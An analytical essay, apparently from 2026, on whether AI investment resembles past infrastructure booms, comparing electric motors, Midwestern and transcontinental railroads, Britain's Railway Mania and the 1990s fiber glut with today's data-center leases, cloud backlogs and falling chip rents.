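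The history of the electric motor also suggests an objection to expecting a long delay with AI. People who had no factory did not have to wait for an old one to wear out. In 1897 the Keating Wheel Company built a plant in Connecticut with six wings, a shape that would have been very awkward to power with shafts and belts. A new accounting or design firm could organize itself around AI from the start and take customers from firms that never adapt. Starting such a firm takes less time than building a factory, so the delay could be much shorter for AI. But the new firm would still need licenses, insurance and customers who trusted it.

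Other scholars think electricity is the wrong sort of precedent. *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues, 2025) compares AI models with print, markets and bureaucracies, all of which let people use information that others have gathered. A market price, for example, condenses what thousands of buyers and sellers know into one number. The comparison draws attention to who controls the information, and to the institutions created to limit the damage such systems can do, such as libel law for print and deposit insurance for banking. Farrell and colleagues also insisted that large models were not agents. That claim has weakened since the paper was published in March 2025, because models now carry out long tasks for companies on their own, but the comparison with print does not depend on it.

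### Cars and the people who did not want them

Factory owners chose to buy motors, whereas Kayser-Bril's precedent is about people who would rather not have the new technology, like the central Europeans who disliked cars but ended up needing them. Kayser-Bril expects AI to become just as hard to avoid once it is built into phones, since people already need a phone to take part in civic life.

Lee Vinsel, who studies how people adopt technologies, gives the best reason to doubt this in *GenAI as Normal Technology Adoption* (How to Think About Technology, 2026). He calls the adoption of generative AI so far "totally normal, and boring even". Early users show others what is possible, and most people wait until a tool is obviously useful. If it doesn't help them, they forget about it, whatever its advertisers promised. Phone owners can ignore an AI feature in the same way.

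Vinsel makes an exception for people whose employers tell them to use a tool, because the manager decides for them. Kayser-Bril's precedent is strongest for these workers and for customers of a bank or public office that has replaced its staff with a chatbot. A customer who wants to talk to a person is then like a passenger whose town has closed its tram line. Any count of AI users will include some people who did not choose to use it.

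His further claim, that governments would keep data centers running after a crash for surveillance, is harder to support. Governments have paid for networks for political reasons, as the US government did with the first transcontinental railroad, but that railroad had to be completed to reach California. A government that wanted AI for surveillance would need only some of the existing data centers, and after a crash it could rent or buy them cheaply without rescuing their owners.

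A government that owned AI data centers would also have to keep replacing the computing equipment, which costs far more, relative to the original price, than repairing a highway. The 200-megawatt campus in Van Nieuwerburgh's estimate contains $5.6 billion of this equipment. If it lasts four years, replacing it costs $1.4 billion a year, and a government that owned a hundred such campuses would spend $140 billion a year before paying for electricity or staff. The government could run the old chips for longer, but its systems would fall behind those of other countries.

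Kayser-Bril also assumes that consumers will never pay enough to cover the cost of AI. He wrote in March 2026, and by November OpenAI's revenue was about $50 billion a year. Demand on that scale makes it less likely that data centers would depend on the state, though he could still be right, since the company's commitments exceed that revenue.

Even if the data centers stayed open after a crash, that would not show he was right, because most bankrupt railroads and telecom networks kept running without a political rescue. New owners with smaller debts could cover the operating costs. A government paying for capacity that customers had stopped using would be better evidence for his view. OpenAI's suggestion of a federal guarantee shows only that the company would have liked the help.

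### AI that does AI research

A railroad could carry the rails for its own extension, but engineers still had to design the next locomotive. If AI can do the equivalent of that design work, each model could help produce a better one, which would then produce its own successor sooner. Researchers call this recursive self-improvement, and it is the discontinuity Narayanan had in mind.

Using AI to develop AI has some precedent, because engineers have used computers to design computer chips for decades. The share of the work that AI takes over may be new. In his July lecture, Narayanan told AI researchers that AI's abilities in their own field were advancing very rapidly.

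Doubling an AI agent's success rate can far more than double the time the agent saves. A researcher might hand an agent a three-hour task, spend half an hour checking the attempt, and have to do the whole task if the attempt failed. Handing over the task would then save an average of 15 minutes at a success rate of 25 percent and an hour at 50 percent.

How much AI speeds up a whole project depends on how much work people still have to do. If AI did half of the hours instantly and people did the rest at their usual speed, the project would go twice as fast. If AI did 90 percent, it would go ten times as fast, and at 99 percent, a hundred times. So a modest speedup today is poor evidence against a very large one later, though the size of the speedup depends heavily on the last few percent of the work, which may be the hardest to automate. An agent's success rate on selected tasks cannot simply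 be used as the percentage in this calculation, because it does not measure the share of all research that AI can do.

Kapoor and colleagues think the remaining work differs in kind. They see a growing gap between tasks whose results are easy to check, where AI has improved rapidly, and open-ended ones. When agents running leading models attempted open-ended AI research, expert reviewers rejected their papers. An agent could do well on short tasks and still fail at open-ended research, because a person has usually decided that a three-hour task is worth doing before handing it over. The result may not hold for long, and Kapoor and colleagues plan to repeat the test regularly with better models.

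In *AI is not a normal technology*, the pseudonymous blogger theahura (2026) thinks the burden of proof has shifted to people who believe AI will stop short of some human ability. Developers can pay people to record themselves doing almost any job, then train a model on the recordings. In this view, the only disagreement left is whether AI will eventually be able to do everything people can.

People can also disagree about how long the rest of the economy would take to respond. Narayanan argues that no achievement in a laboratory will suddenly put everyone out of work, and the history of the electric motor partly supports his view. Manufacturers could buy good motors long before most of them had a suitable building, and a better motor would not have helped much. If AI improves faster than companies can change, the gap between what it can do and what people use it for will grow. But the comparison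 fails if AI can also do the reorganizing. A motor could not redesign a factory, but an AI able to do any manager's job could plan the reorganized company and run it.

### Inferring a boom from investment

Another way to judge whether AI is unprecedented is to ask what the companies building data centers must expect. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle had capital spending of $155 billion in 2022. In *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, Wachter and Wachter (2026) put the total for 2024 through 2027 at $2,452 billion and calculate how much more productive the AI business must have become for this spending to break even.

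They assume that a quarter of the equipment wears out each year, so spending of $155 billion in 2022 would have maintained a stock worth $620 billion. In their model, if productivity is multiplied by *m*, companies want *m* times as much equipment. Over the four years they must replace what wears out in the first year (0.25 of the old stock), expand the stock (*m* − 1), and then replace a quarter of the larger stock in each of the other three years (0.75*m*):

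620 × (0.25 + (*m* − 1) + 0.75*m*) = 2,452, which gives *m* ≈ 2.7

An increase of that size in the AI business alone would add about 5 percent to American GDP by 2030. Wachter and Wachter also describe outcomes of 20 and 58 percent, which require one or two more jumps of the same size. They assume a 50 percent chance of another jump in each of 2029 and 2030, because that expresses the greatest possible uncertainty. They do not derive these additional jumps from the investment figures.

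The figure of 2.7 also rests on assumptions. Three-quarters of the spending comes from forecasts for 2026 and 2027, and none of the five companies had given formal guidance for 2027. The calculation also treats the spending as a response to a gain that had already happened by 2024. If companies were instead investing in the hope of future gains, the true figure is lower. Above all, the calculation assumes that the companies as a group are not wasting their money. Investment reflects what managers believe, and they may be wrong. Telecom companies more than doubled their yearly investment between 1995 and 2000, and the same reasoning would have implied a large gain in their productivity shortly before many of them went bankrupt.

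Wachter and Wachter acknowledge this and name the fiber boom as an example. They also consider a race in which every company spends as though it will win. When they repeat the calculation for each company separately, the figures range from 2.0 for Amazon to 6.1 for Oracle, which started from only $5 billion of spending in 2022. No single company therefore accounts for the result. All five could still be too optimistic, though cautious managers could also be investing less than the technology justifies.

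Wachter and Wachter call the American railroad boom the closest precedent for AI. Income per person in the United States nearly tripled between 1850 and 1910. The country had lost 63 percent of its peak track mileage by 2020, but cars and highways caused that loss long after the boom. Wachter and Wachter expect companies to replace nearly all of today's chips within about four years, so they think whether the chips earn back their cost before then matters much more than whether some end up idle.

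The short life of AI chips is hard to reconcile with the electricity precedent. Manufacturers needed about forty years to get most of the benefit from electric motors, and an AI company would replace its chips ten times in that period. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right about the pace of change, the investment in chips pays off only if customers spend heavily on AI long before they have reorganized their work around it.

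## Whether railroads and fiber were built before there was demand

A company that borrows to build a network owes interest before its first customer arrives, so it needs customers soon. According to FEE, a free-market educational foundation, commentators around 2001 described both the web and the railroads as "built ahead of demand" as Americans argued about the surplus of fiber-optic cable. Economic historians had been testing the claim about railroads since the 1960s. They got different answers for the Midwest, the far West and Britain.

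A company builds ahead of demand if no price it could charge at the opening would cover both its running costs and a normal return on the money invested. It relies on later growth to make up the difference. Suppose a railroad costs $2 million and its investors could earn 7 percent elsewhere. It has to earn $140,000 a year after running costs to match that. If it earns $60,000 in the first year and 15 percent more each year after that, it doesn't reach $140,000 until the eighth year. By then it is about $316,000 behind, before any interest on the shortfall. Ridership alone doesn't show whether a railroad was built ahead of demand, because a line with half-empty trains can be profitable if fares are high, and a crowded line can lose money if it cost too much to build.

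Historians find it hard to test whether railroads were built before there was demand, because a railroad attracts its own customers. If promoters announce a line through a county of 2,000 people, and 4,000 settlers arrive to buy land near the route before it opens, the county will have 6,000 people on opening day. A historian who looks at that number will conclude that the railroad followed the settlers, although most of the residents came because of it. Counting only the people who arrive afterward can credit the railroad with settlers who would have come anyway, because promoters prefer places that are already growing.

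### Fishlow's three tests

Nineteenth-century writers generally thought the railroads had come before the settlers. A New Orleans newspaper claimed in 1860 that nine-tenths of American railroads had originally run through uncut forest, unplowed prairie and wild valleys. Salomon van Oss, a British investment adviser, wrote in 1893 that "the American railroad came in advance of the settlers".

In *American Railroads and the Transformation of the Ante-Bellum Economy* (1965), the economic historian Albert Fishlow tested whether Midwestern railroads were built ahead of demand before the Civil War. If they were, lenders should have charged more interest on lines that were years from making a profit, and profits should have been poor at first and better later. He checked both, and he compared the routes with earlier settlement to see whether companies had built first in counties with few settlers.

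The evidence contradicted van Oss on all three points. Midwestern railroads were largely profitable from the beginning, and companies built first where people already lived and farmed. Fishlow concluded that these places had been growing before the railroad and would have kept growing without it. He also recognized that some settlers had come expecting a railroad.

Because of that last point, whether a railroad would have enough traffic to pay the interest is a separate question from whether that traffic would have existed if nobody had planned a railroad. Fishlow's profit figures show that Midwestern railroads generally had enough traffic. They can't fully settle the second question, because settlers who came early in the hope of a train paid the same fares as those who would have come anyway.

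The dates are also less reliable than they seem. *Railroad Investment Before the Civil War* (Wicker, 1960) compared the two standard counts of new American track and found that they nearly agreed on the total by 1859 but differed widely for single years. For 1856, one gave 3,702 new miles and the other 1,471. Opening dates also lag behind spending. The Baltimore and Ohio opened its first 13 miles in May 1830, but it had done most of the expensive grading and masonry the year before, when anyone thinking of buying land nearby could see the work.

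### Counties before and after the railroad

Fishlow never measured how much a railroad changed the places it reached, partly because the computing and statistical methods did not exist yet. Atack, Bateman and colleagues tried to measure this with digital maps in *Did Railroads Induce or Follow Economic Growth?* (2009). For five states, they used maps that University of Wisconsin students had drawn before the First World War from old railroad travel guides, which publishers had updated often because passengers needed current timetables. For Iowa and Missouri, they used scanned state maps, which are less reliable because some mapmakers drew lines that companies had planned but never finished.

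They then looked at 278 Midwestern counties that had no railroad in 1850. By 1860, 195 of them had one and 83 did not. The table gives the share of people living in places with at least 2,500 inhabitants.

| Counties | 1840 | 1850 | 1860 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Got a railroad in the 1850s (195) | 2.9% | 8.4% | 14.3% |
| Still had none in 1860 (83) | 0% | 0.3% | 2.5% |

In the 1850s the urban share rose by 5.9 percentage points in the railroad counties and by 2.2 points in the others. The difference, 3.7 points, is a first estimate of the railroad's effect. This method, called difference-in-differences, assumes that the urban share would have changed by the same amount in both groups without the railroad.

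Data from the 1840s cast doubt on that assumption. None of these counties had a railroad that decade, yet the urban share rose by 5.5 points in the future railroad counties and by 0.3 points in the others. The same subtraction therefore gives a railroad "effect" of 5.2 points. Promoters had evidently picked places that were already becoming more urban. They also favored counties with valuable crops and tended to avoid those with a navigable river, where bridges were expensive and steamboats competed for freight.

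Atack and colleagues therefore adjusted for earlier growth, farm output, waterways and differences between states. The adjusted estimate was 3.6 points, almost unchanged. Counties that gained a railroad held 78.5 percent of the sample's population, so the railroad accounts for about 2.8 points (3.6 × 0.785) of the overall 4.8-point rise, or 58 percent.

By contrast, population density rose by similar amounts in both groups during the 1850s, about 78 percent in the railroad counties and about 72 percent in the others, and the gap could easily be chance. After the same adjustments, railroads account for only about 5 percent of the growth in density, much as Fishlow had believed.

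The two findings are consistent if railroads changed where people lived within a county more than how many moved there. Trains stopped in towns, and merchants and workshops set up near the stations. Farmers who earned more from their crops also spent more on things made or sold in towns. Some people moved to towns that seemed likely to get a railroad before the tracks arrived, which Atack and colleagues describe as "demand, so to speak, ahead of building".

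Adjustments can only remove differences that somebody has measured, so Atack and colleagues also looked for an instrument, which is economists' term for something that made a railroad more likely without affecting towns in any other way. Between 1824 and 1838, the federal government lent army engineers to survey possible transport routes, including 61 for railroads. One ran from near Akron, Ohio, to the Hudson River. The researchers drew a straight line between the ends of each railroad survey and marked the counties it crossed. Those counties were about 28 percentage points more likely to get a railroad in the 1850s, probably because promoters could use the surveys for free.

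They estimated that a railroad raised the urban share by 8.9 points, using only the part of railroad access that these lines predict. But the margin of error is so wide that the true effect could be slightly below zero or more than 20 points. The government may also have surveyed routes between places it already expected to matter, though counties on the lines had not grown unusually fast in the 1840s. The estimate is consistent with the figure of 58 percent but adds little support for it.

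### Land cleared in advance

Railroads also gave farmers a reason to clear more land. Suppose wheat sells in town for $1 a bushel, costs 60 cents to grow, and costs 2 cents a mile to haul by wagon. Farmers more than 20 miles away can't sell it at a profit. If a railroad cuts the hauling cost to half a cent a mile, the limit moves to 80 miles.

A farmer could clear only five to ten acres a year, and clearing cost more than $10 an acre when raw land often sold for about a dollar. In *The Impact of Access to Rail Transportation on Agricultural Improvement*, Atack and Margo used the same 278 counties to estimate how much of this work the railroads had prompted. The share of farmland that was improved, or made ready for use, rose from 41.1 to 56.7 percent in counties that gained a railroad and from 33.7 to 42.1 percent in the rest. The difference was 7.2 points, or 4.8 after adjustments, enough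 to explain a quarter of the total increase.

The paper treats a quarter as the minimum share of the 1850s increase in cleared land that railroads caused, because some farmers cleared land before the railroad arrived. A farmer who expected a train in 1853 would have started clearing before 1850, and that work doesn't count as growth in the 1850s. A farmer who expected one in 1862 would have been clearing during the 1850s in a county without a railroad, which makes the difference between counties with and without railroads look smaller. The estimate based on army surveys was much larger, at 19.2 points, which would mean that railroads caused slightly more than all of the increase.

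Atack and Margo get their higher figure, just over two-thirds, by averaging the two estimates. The average has no strong justification beyond the fact that the data don't rule it out. They also mistakenly multiply by 0.771 instead of 0.717, the share their own table gives for land in counties that gained a railroad. Correcting this lowers the result to 63 percent.

In contrast, an earlier study, *Railroads and Local Economic Development* (Haines and Margo, 2006), compared 672 counties in 14 states and found that gaining a railroad was associated with a smaller share of improved land. Its counties included much of the East and South, and 71 percent of the population it covered already had a railroad or navigable waterway nearby in 1850. It also divided improved land by the total area of the county, while the later study divided it by the area of farms. The later study's measure can therefore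 rise even when nobody clears any land. If farms cover 50,000 acres, of which 20,000 are improved, the measure is 40 percent. If the farmers then sell 10,000 acres of woodland to a lumber company, it rises to 50 percent. The claim that railroads drove the clearing of the Midwest is therefore plausible, but less certain than the finding about towns.

### Private and social returns in the West

The Midwestern results don't apply to the lines across the plains and mountains, where few people lived. Historians of these lines have mostly studied private and social returns on investment. The private return is what the railroad's owners earn. The social return adds the gains of everyone else, such as a farmer whose land becomes more valuable or a passenger who saves a week of travel. Suppose a line costs $10 million to build and earns $500,000 a year after expenses, while landowners along it gain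 $700,000 a year. The private return is 5 percent and the social return is 12 percent. If investors can earn 8 percent elsewhere, they won't build the line, although the country would be better off if they did.

Robert Fogel argued in *The Union Pacific Railroad: A Case in Premature Enterprise* (1960) that the line was premature because private investors would not have built it unaided in the 1860s. Yet between 1870 and 1879 it earned an average of 11.6 percent a year on the cost of construction, not counting government aid, and its social return averaged 29.9 percent. Investors had been too pessimistic, since the line found enough traffic within a few years.

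Mercer (1970), in *Rates of Return for Land-Grant Railroads*, objected that Fogel's estimate of the social return was lowered by leaving out the gains of passengers and of shippers who sent goods between regions, and raised by leaving out what the government lost by waiting years for interest on its loans. He also objected that Fogel averaged each year's earnings as a share of construction costs, which ignores when the money came in.

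Average earnings overstate the return on a railroad that opens ahead of demand, because its best earnings come last. Suppose a railroad costs $100 million and its owners sell it for the same amount after five years. If it earns $4 million in the first year and $4 million more each year after that, its earnings average 12 percent of its cost, but the true annual return is about 11.2 percent. If the same earnings arrive in the opposite order, the average is still 12 percent but the true return is about 13 percent.

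Mercer's own method counts all spending and earnings in the year they occurred. He applied it to the Central Pacific, which built the western part of the first transcontinental line, together with the other railroads it controlled. *The Central Pacific Railroad and the Railroad Land Grant Controversy* (Fleisig, 1975) reports that Mercer found a private return of 12.9 percent without the land grant and 14.1 percent with it. Mercer's preferred estimate of the social return was 24.1 percent, but it ranged from 12.7 to 35.2 percent under different assumptions.

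On these figures the land grant added little, and the Central Pacific had more customers than people tend to assume. Wagons were already hauling some of the traffic before the track was laid. In January 1865 the promoters forecast earnings of $3.8 million on the first 31 miles by counting this freight, much of which went to and from the silver mines of the Comstock Lode in Nevada.

In notes to his book on the Spatial History Project's *Railroaded* site, Richard White accepts that the Central Pacific and the Union Pacific could each make money as a regional railroad, one serving San Francisco and the other Omaha, but denies that they could do so as a single route across the continent. In another note on Stanford University's site, he objects that Mercer treated the Central Pacific as a whole, which hides the part White thinks the company built too early. White argues that the California lines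 would have attracted private money without any subsidy, while the stretch through Nevada and Utah probably could not have supported itself. He adds that the companies' books were so corrupt that nobody can make a definitive case about either railroad.

White's point about averages is strong, and it applies to any large network. A company can have plenty of customers in one place and lose money in another, and its total return doesn't show which investments came too soon. The objection about the books applies equally to both sides, since White's account of the losses also depends on company records.

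Fishlow's interest-rate test is also unreliable in the West. In 1868 and 1869 the average American railroad bond yielded between 7.1 and 7.4 percent, while Central Pacific first mortgage bonds yielded only about 6 percent. Lenders seem to have regarded the Central Pacific as unusually safe, but that may be only because they expected the government to absorb the first losses. Congress had agreed in 1864 that private bondholders would have first claim on the railroad, ahead of the government.

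The four men who started the Central Pacific could get rich by building the line, whether or not anyone used it, so their eagerness does not show that they expected enough traffic. They paid $60,000 for their original shares. Fleisig calculates that they made at least 90 percent a year on that money by 1869, even if the shares had ended up worthless, because they also owned the construction companies that built the line.

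Mercer (1974), in *Building Ahead of Demand*, extended the analysis to seven railroad systems, six American and one Canadian, using the return on ordinary shares as the benchmark. He also pointed out that if even the social return on a line was lower than what the same money could have earned elsewhere, the line did little for development, even if it was built long before settlers arrived.

Bankruptcies don't settle the matter either. A review published by the Independent Institute points out that returns on capital were falling in the late nineteenth century, especially in Europe, so investors in the transcontinentals may not have had better options. To show that they wasted their money, a critic would have to compare a portfolio of transcontinental securities with one of utilities or manufacturers over the same years. White also argues that the transcontinentals harmed people other than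 their investors, and such a comparison would not address that claim.

### Traffic forecasts in the Railway Mania

Demand for railways should have been easy to forecast in 1840s Britain, because the towns they would serve already existed. Promoters hired "traffic takers" to count the people and goods moving along a route and estimate how many would go by rail. In *Collective hallucinations and inefficient markets*, Odlyzko (2010) compares estimates that six prominent railways made in 1836 with their results in 1843, and finds that forecasts from the 1830s had been remarkably accurate.

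The forecasts of the 1840s were much worse. Odlyzko (2012), in *The Railway Mania*, reports that promoters on average promised revenue of £2,000 a year for each mile of new line, but most new lines brought in between £1,000 and £1,500. They also promised to build for about £20,000 a mile, but the actual cost was usually 50 to 100 percent higher. Yearly revenue, before the company paid for coal or wages, was therefore about 3 or 4 percent of the construction cost instead of the promised 10 percent.

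Across Britain too, demand for rail travel grew quickly between 1845 and 1850, but track grew much faster. In 1845 the railways had 2,536 miles in service and took in £8.8 million, or about £3,470 a mile. In 1850 they had 6,621 miles and took in £13.8 million, or £2,080 a mile. They had added 4,085 miles and £5 million in revenue, about £1,200 for each new mile.

One reason is that the traffic takers' method did not account for competition. If 50,000 people a year travel between two towns, one railway can reasonably plan to carry most of them. If three companies each count the same 50,000, each forecast may be sound on its own, but together the forecasts add up to three times the actual traffic. A promoter could largely ignore rivals in 1843, when Parliament authorized only 91 miles of railway, but not in 1846, when it authorized 4,538 miles.

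Returns also depended on construction costs, and on the East Anglian Railway the cost overrun reduced the return more than the shortfall in traffic did. The promoters planned 87 miles for £764,400 and expected a yearly profit of £58,506, a return of 7.7 percent. By the end of 1848 the company had built only 68 miles, for £1,247,382. In 1855 the line still took in only £687 a mile, against a forecast of £1,070. If running costs took the share of revenue that the promoters had planned, the return was about 2.4 percent. With the same traffic but the original cost per mile, it would have been 4.9 percent.

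Some of what people call a lack of demand is a mistake about cost. Building among established towns also didn't guarantee a profit. Britain's new lines did this and disappointed their investors, while the early railroads of the Midwest, which had far fewer people, were largely profitable.

Odlyzko (2010) argues that reliable figures available at the time showed that traffic would fall short. Investors ignored them, partly because similar warnings in the 1830s had turned out to be wrong. Odlyzko (2016) argues that central planning in the 1840s would have produced an even less efficient network, because nobody yet knew how far the technology would improve or how many people would use it. These arguments are compatible, because people could have known that the country was building too much without knowing which lines it should build instead.

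### Doubling every 100 days

The American fiber boom of the 1990s also relied on a forecast of traffic. WorldCom claimed that internet traffic was doubling every 100 days. Kerry Coffman and Andrew Odlyzko, then at AT&T's research laboratories, estimated in *The Size and Growth Rate of the Internet* (1998) that traffic had grown about that fast in 1995 and 1996, when the web was new to most people. By 1997 growth had slowed to roughly one doubling a year, but people went on quoting the old rate for years.

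Both rates sound fast, and the difference is easy to underestimate. If traffic doubles every 100 days, it multiplies in *d* days by

2^(*d* ÷ 100)

A year contains 3.65 such doublings, and three years contain 10.95.

| Time | Doubling every 100 days | Doubling every year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 12.6 times | 2 times |
| 2 years | 158 times | 4 times |
| 3 years | 1,978 times | 8 times |

A company that believed the faster rate and built enough for the third year would have had about 250 times the capacity it needed, even though demand had just grown eightfold.

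Nobody built on that scale, but the mistaken rate made ordinary caution look foolish. If traffic grows more than twelvefold in a year, surplus capacity fills within a few months, and a company that builds too little loses customers to its rivals. If traffic only doubles each year, the same surplus takes much longer to fill. The companies' conflicting claims were a warning sign. WorldCom claimed roughly tenfold growth a year, while Global Crossing, which sold similar services, claimed only a doubling. Lenders could have asked why the figures were so far apart.

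Relative to the size of the economy, the fiber boom cost much less than the Railway Mania. Odlyzko puts the cost of new long-distance fiber in the United States at around $100 billion, and he estimates that the Mania was equivalent to about $4 trillion in the US economy of 2009.

### How much of the fiber was dark

In 2001 the Wall Street Journal reported that less than 3 percent of the capacity of American fiber networks was in use. It concluded, as quoted by FEE, that much of the fiber "may remain dark forever". Dark fiber is installed cable that carries no traffic. The percentage became a popular measure of the industry's folly, but people used "capacity" to mean several different things.

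A cable contains many glass strands. To light a strand, its owner attaches a laser at one end and a receiver at the other. One strand can carry many beams at once, each at its own wavelength, or color. Each beam needs its own equipment. The beams carry whatever data customers send, which varies from minute to minute.

Suppose a cable has 100 strands and its owner has lit 10 of them. Each strand could carry 80 wavelengths, but the owner has bought equipment for only 8. On average, customers use a quarter of what those wavelengths can carry. Then

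- 10 percent of the fiber is lit;
- 1 percent of the possible wavelengths are lit (80 out of 8,000);
- traffic fills 25 percent of the lit capacity, but only 0.25 percent of what the cable could carry with all its equipment installed.

If the equipment on a fiber cable can use only 1 percent of the cable's potential capacity, and average traffic fills a quarter of that, the cable is 99.75 percent empty. Its operator might still be planning to buy more equipment, because a network that is a quarter full on average may be close to its limit at the busiest hour. In *Data Networks Are Lightly Utilized, and Will Stay That Way*, Odlyzko found that internet backbone links typically ran at 10 to 15 percent of capacity even in the boom years. Owners needed room for bursts of traffic, growth, and data rerouted when another link failed.

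A company also had good reasons to lay strands it didn't need yet. Much of the cost of a cable goes into obtaining a right of way and digging the trench. Extra strands cost little while the trench is open, and digging it again would cost nearly as much as the first time. The lasers that send signals through the strands can be bought later, as they are needed. Samuel Insull took the same approach with electricity when he installed oversized feeders but bought generators only as he needed them. A high share of dark strands is therefore weak evidence that any one company made a mistake.

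Better evidence comes from the number of separate trenches on the same route, because each owner has paid for the expensive part again.

Traffic had to double about five times to grow from 3 percent of capacity to 100 percent. If it doubled every 100 days, the owners would have had to wait less than a year and a half, which matches the forecasts Global Crossing's chief executive remembered, that the surplus would disappear within a year or two. If it doubled once a year, they would have had to wait about five years, which was too long for a company as deep in debt as Global Crossing.

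Even the figure of five years assumes that capacity stayed the same, but it grew. Equipment makers kept increasing the number of wavelengths a strand could carry and the amount of data on each. When a new laser system doubles what a strand can carry, the network's utilization falls by half, even if no cable has been added and no customers have left. If the equipment improves as fast as traffic grows, an owner can serve twice as many customers every year without lighting another strand.

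## Whether AI data centers are being built before there is demand

A tenant that leases AI chips for five years pays for them even when they are idle, so a data center can be fully leased while half its chips are unused. The owner still earns rent as long as the tenant can pay. Judging whether companies are building AI capacity ahead of demand therefore requires knowing who has agreed to pay for it and where those customers get their money. The answers differ for data centers that are operating, under construction or only announced.

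### From announcement to service

In March 2026 Van Nieuwerburgh estimated that the United States had about 50 gigawatts of data center capacity in service and another 36 under construction. Announced and planned projects could add as much as 200 gigawatts by 2032. The 50 gigawatts include the capacity of many older data centers that store files and run websites. A rack of ordinary servers there draws 5 to 10 kilowatts, while a rack of AI chips can draw 80 to 120.

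A lack of customers matters least for data centers that have only been announced, because their backers have spent little and can still cancel them. British promoters never built most of the railways they proposed in 1845. Van Nieuwerburgh warns that shortages of power and chips may likewise keep developers from finishing all the data centers they have planned.

Mistakes about demand become expensive once construction starts. In *Datacenters 2027*, Eliahou Ontiveros, Knuhtsen and Patel (2026) counted 60 gigawatts of data center capacity under construction in October. They work for SemiAnalysis, a research firm that tracks chips and data centers, and were responding to investor Brad Gerstner's guess that builders would complete only about 25 gigawatts in 2027. They wrote that 40 campuses alone would deliver more than 24 gigawatts, and that most of these were over half finished, with cooling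 and electrical equipment already in place. Their count is later than Van Nieuwerburgh's and seems to cover the whole world, so comparing the two doesn't show how fast American construction grew.

Tenants reportedly signed $1.3 trillion of data center leases in the first nine and a half months of 2026. Builders with a signed lease already have their first customer, whereas the Northern Pacific railroad laid track before the settlers it hoped to serve had arrived.

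SpaceX is more like the Northern Pacific. According to *英伟达顶尖GPU价格首次“环比下跌”，需求崩了吗？* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, SpaceX is building 3 gigawatts of capacity to rent out short-term, believing that customers will come once the capacity exists. At Van Nieuwerburgh's $41 billion per gigawatt, that would cost about $123 billion. If customers don't come, SpaceX could use some of the capacity to train its own AI model, Grok.

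### What the order books contain

The three largest cloud companies publish a backlog, the total they expect to earn from contracts that customers have already signed. Sean (2026), in *AWS vs Azure vs Google Cloud*, an article on the investment site Second Order by TKN, gives these figures:

| Company | Backlog on September 30, 2026 | When the money is due | Growth in cloud revenue over a year |
|---|---|---|---|
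| Amazon Web Services (AWS) | about $578 billion | 6.1 years left on average | 39% |
| Microsoft | $677 billion | 2.3 years on average | 48% |
| Google Cloud | $560.8 billion | just over 55% within 24 months | 103% |

Microsoft's backlog covers all its business customers, including those who buy only office software, while its growth rate is for its cloud service, Azure. All three companies said in October that they could not add capacity as fast as customers were signing up for it. *Hyperscalers Stack* (Second Order by TKN, 2026) reports that AWS says it is sold out into 2028.

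Cloud companies have an incentive to say that computing capacity is scarce, but their profits support the claim. Google Cloud's operating margin, the share of revenue left after running costs, rose from 23.7 to 36.2 percent in a year. A company with many idle data centers would still have to record the wear on its equipment as a cost, so its margin would probably fall. The rising margin is good evidence of demand for the data centers in service, but not for those under construction, because companies don't start recording that cost until the equipment is ready to use.

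A backlog also depends on a few customers. Before its initial public offering, Anthropic disclosed that it had committed to pay Google at least $121.3 billion, Amazon $110.0 billion and Microsoft $44.9 billion. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) explains that Anthropic must pay for capacity only as the cloud companies deliver it, but must pay even if it doesn't use it. These commitments equal about 22 percent of Google Cloud's backlog, 19 percent of Amazon's and 7 percent of Microsoft's. The percentages are approximate because Anthropic filed the document a month after the date of the backlogs and may have signed some of the contracts in between.

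Contracts of this kind protect the cloud companies if a customer needs less computing than it expected, but not if the customer can't pay. They can also lead to the same demand being counted twice, just as British traffic takers counted the same travelers for rival railways. If OpenAI and Anthropic each sign for enough computing to serve most of the world's businesses, both contracts go into a backlog, even though the two companies can't both win the same customers.

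Smaller companies that rent out chips have more at stake. CoreWeave, one of the largest of these, had a revenue backlog of $132.5 billion on September 30. *Revenue Backlog vs RPO* (Sean, 2026) compares this with the $132.3 billion reported under accounting rules, which includes $10.0 billion that customers had paid in advance. CoreWeave therefore still had to collect about $122 billion and supply the computing for the full $132.3 billion.

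Some suppliers have barely started in business. Cape Fear Advisors' *Adding It Up* (2026) finds that the AI labs' largest commitments were 9.9 times the supplier's yearly revenue for Oracle, 2,057 times for SB Energy and 3,133 times for Nscale. A supplier with such a high ratio has to raise nearly all its construction money from outsiders, who are relying on the lab's promise. The supplier has customers for its capacity, but its lenders face much the same risk as if it had no customers and the lab were building for itself.

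Cloud companies may also have signed contracts to buy servers, power or buildings that they have not yet received. According to *Purchase Commitments, Explained* (Sean, 2026), these commitments stay off the balance sheet until the supplier delivers, and the big buyers don't all count them in the same way. Investors therefore can't simply subtract what cloud companies have promised to spend from what customers have promised to pay.

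### Falling rents in November

If companies had built far more data centers than customers wanted, chip rents should have fallen, but for most of 2026 they did not. In April, SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* introduced a public index of rents for the H100, an older Nvidia GPU (graphics processing unit, the kind of chip most AI models run on). In *AI*, an issue of his newsletter, Parekh (2026) reports that rents for the newer B200 had risen 48 percent since late August, while Anthropic's prices for using its models had fallen 49 percent. He takes this as some support for the argument that when AI gets cheaper, people use so much more of it that they need more chips in total.

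High chip rents exaggerated the shortage, though. According to 凤凰网, AI labs and cloud companies had tied up nearly all new chips in five-year contracts, so hardly anyone was signing leases shorter than three years. In such a small market, a few desperate renters can push the price very high, regardless of conditions in the rest of the industry.

Rents for AI chips fell in November. SemiAnalysis put the drop at 10 percent for leases on the B300 and GB300, two of Nvidia's best chips. It was the first monthly fall on record for most types of contract. An index of completed deals that Parekh quotes showed B300 rents down 24 percent since mid-October. SpaceX cut the rent it charges for small groups of chips from between $15 and $15.50 an hour per chip to between $10 and $12, about what its largest customers were already paying. Anthropic decided not to renew its lease on about 50,000 older H200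 chips, and SpaceX offered them to new tenants at around $5 an hour, below the market rate of $6.53. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* describes a "sudden overhang of supply".

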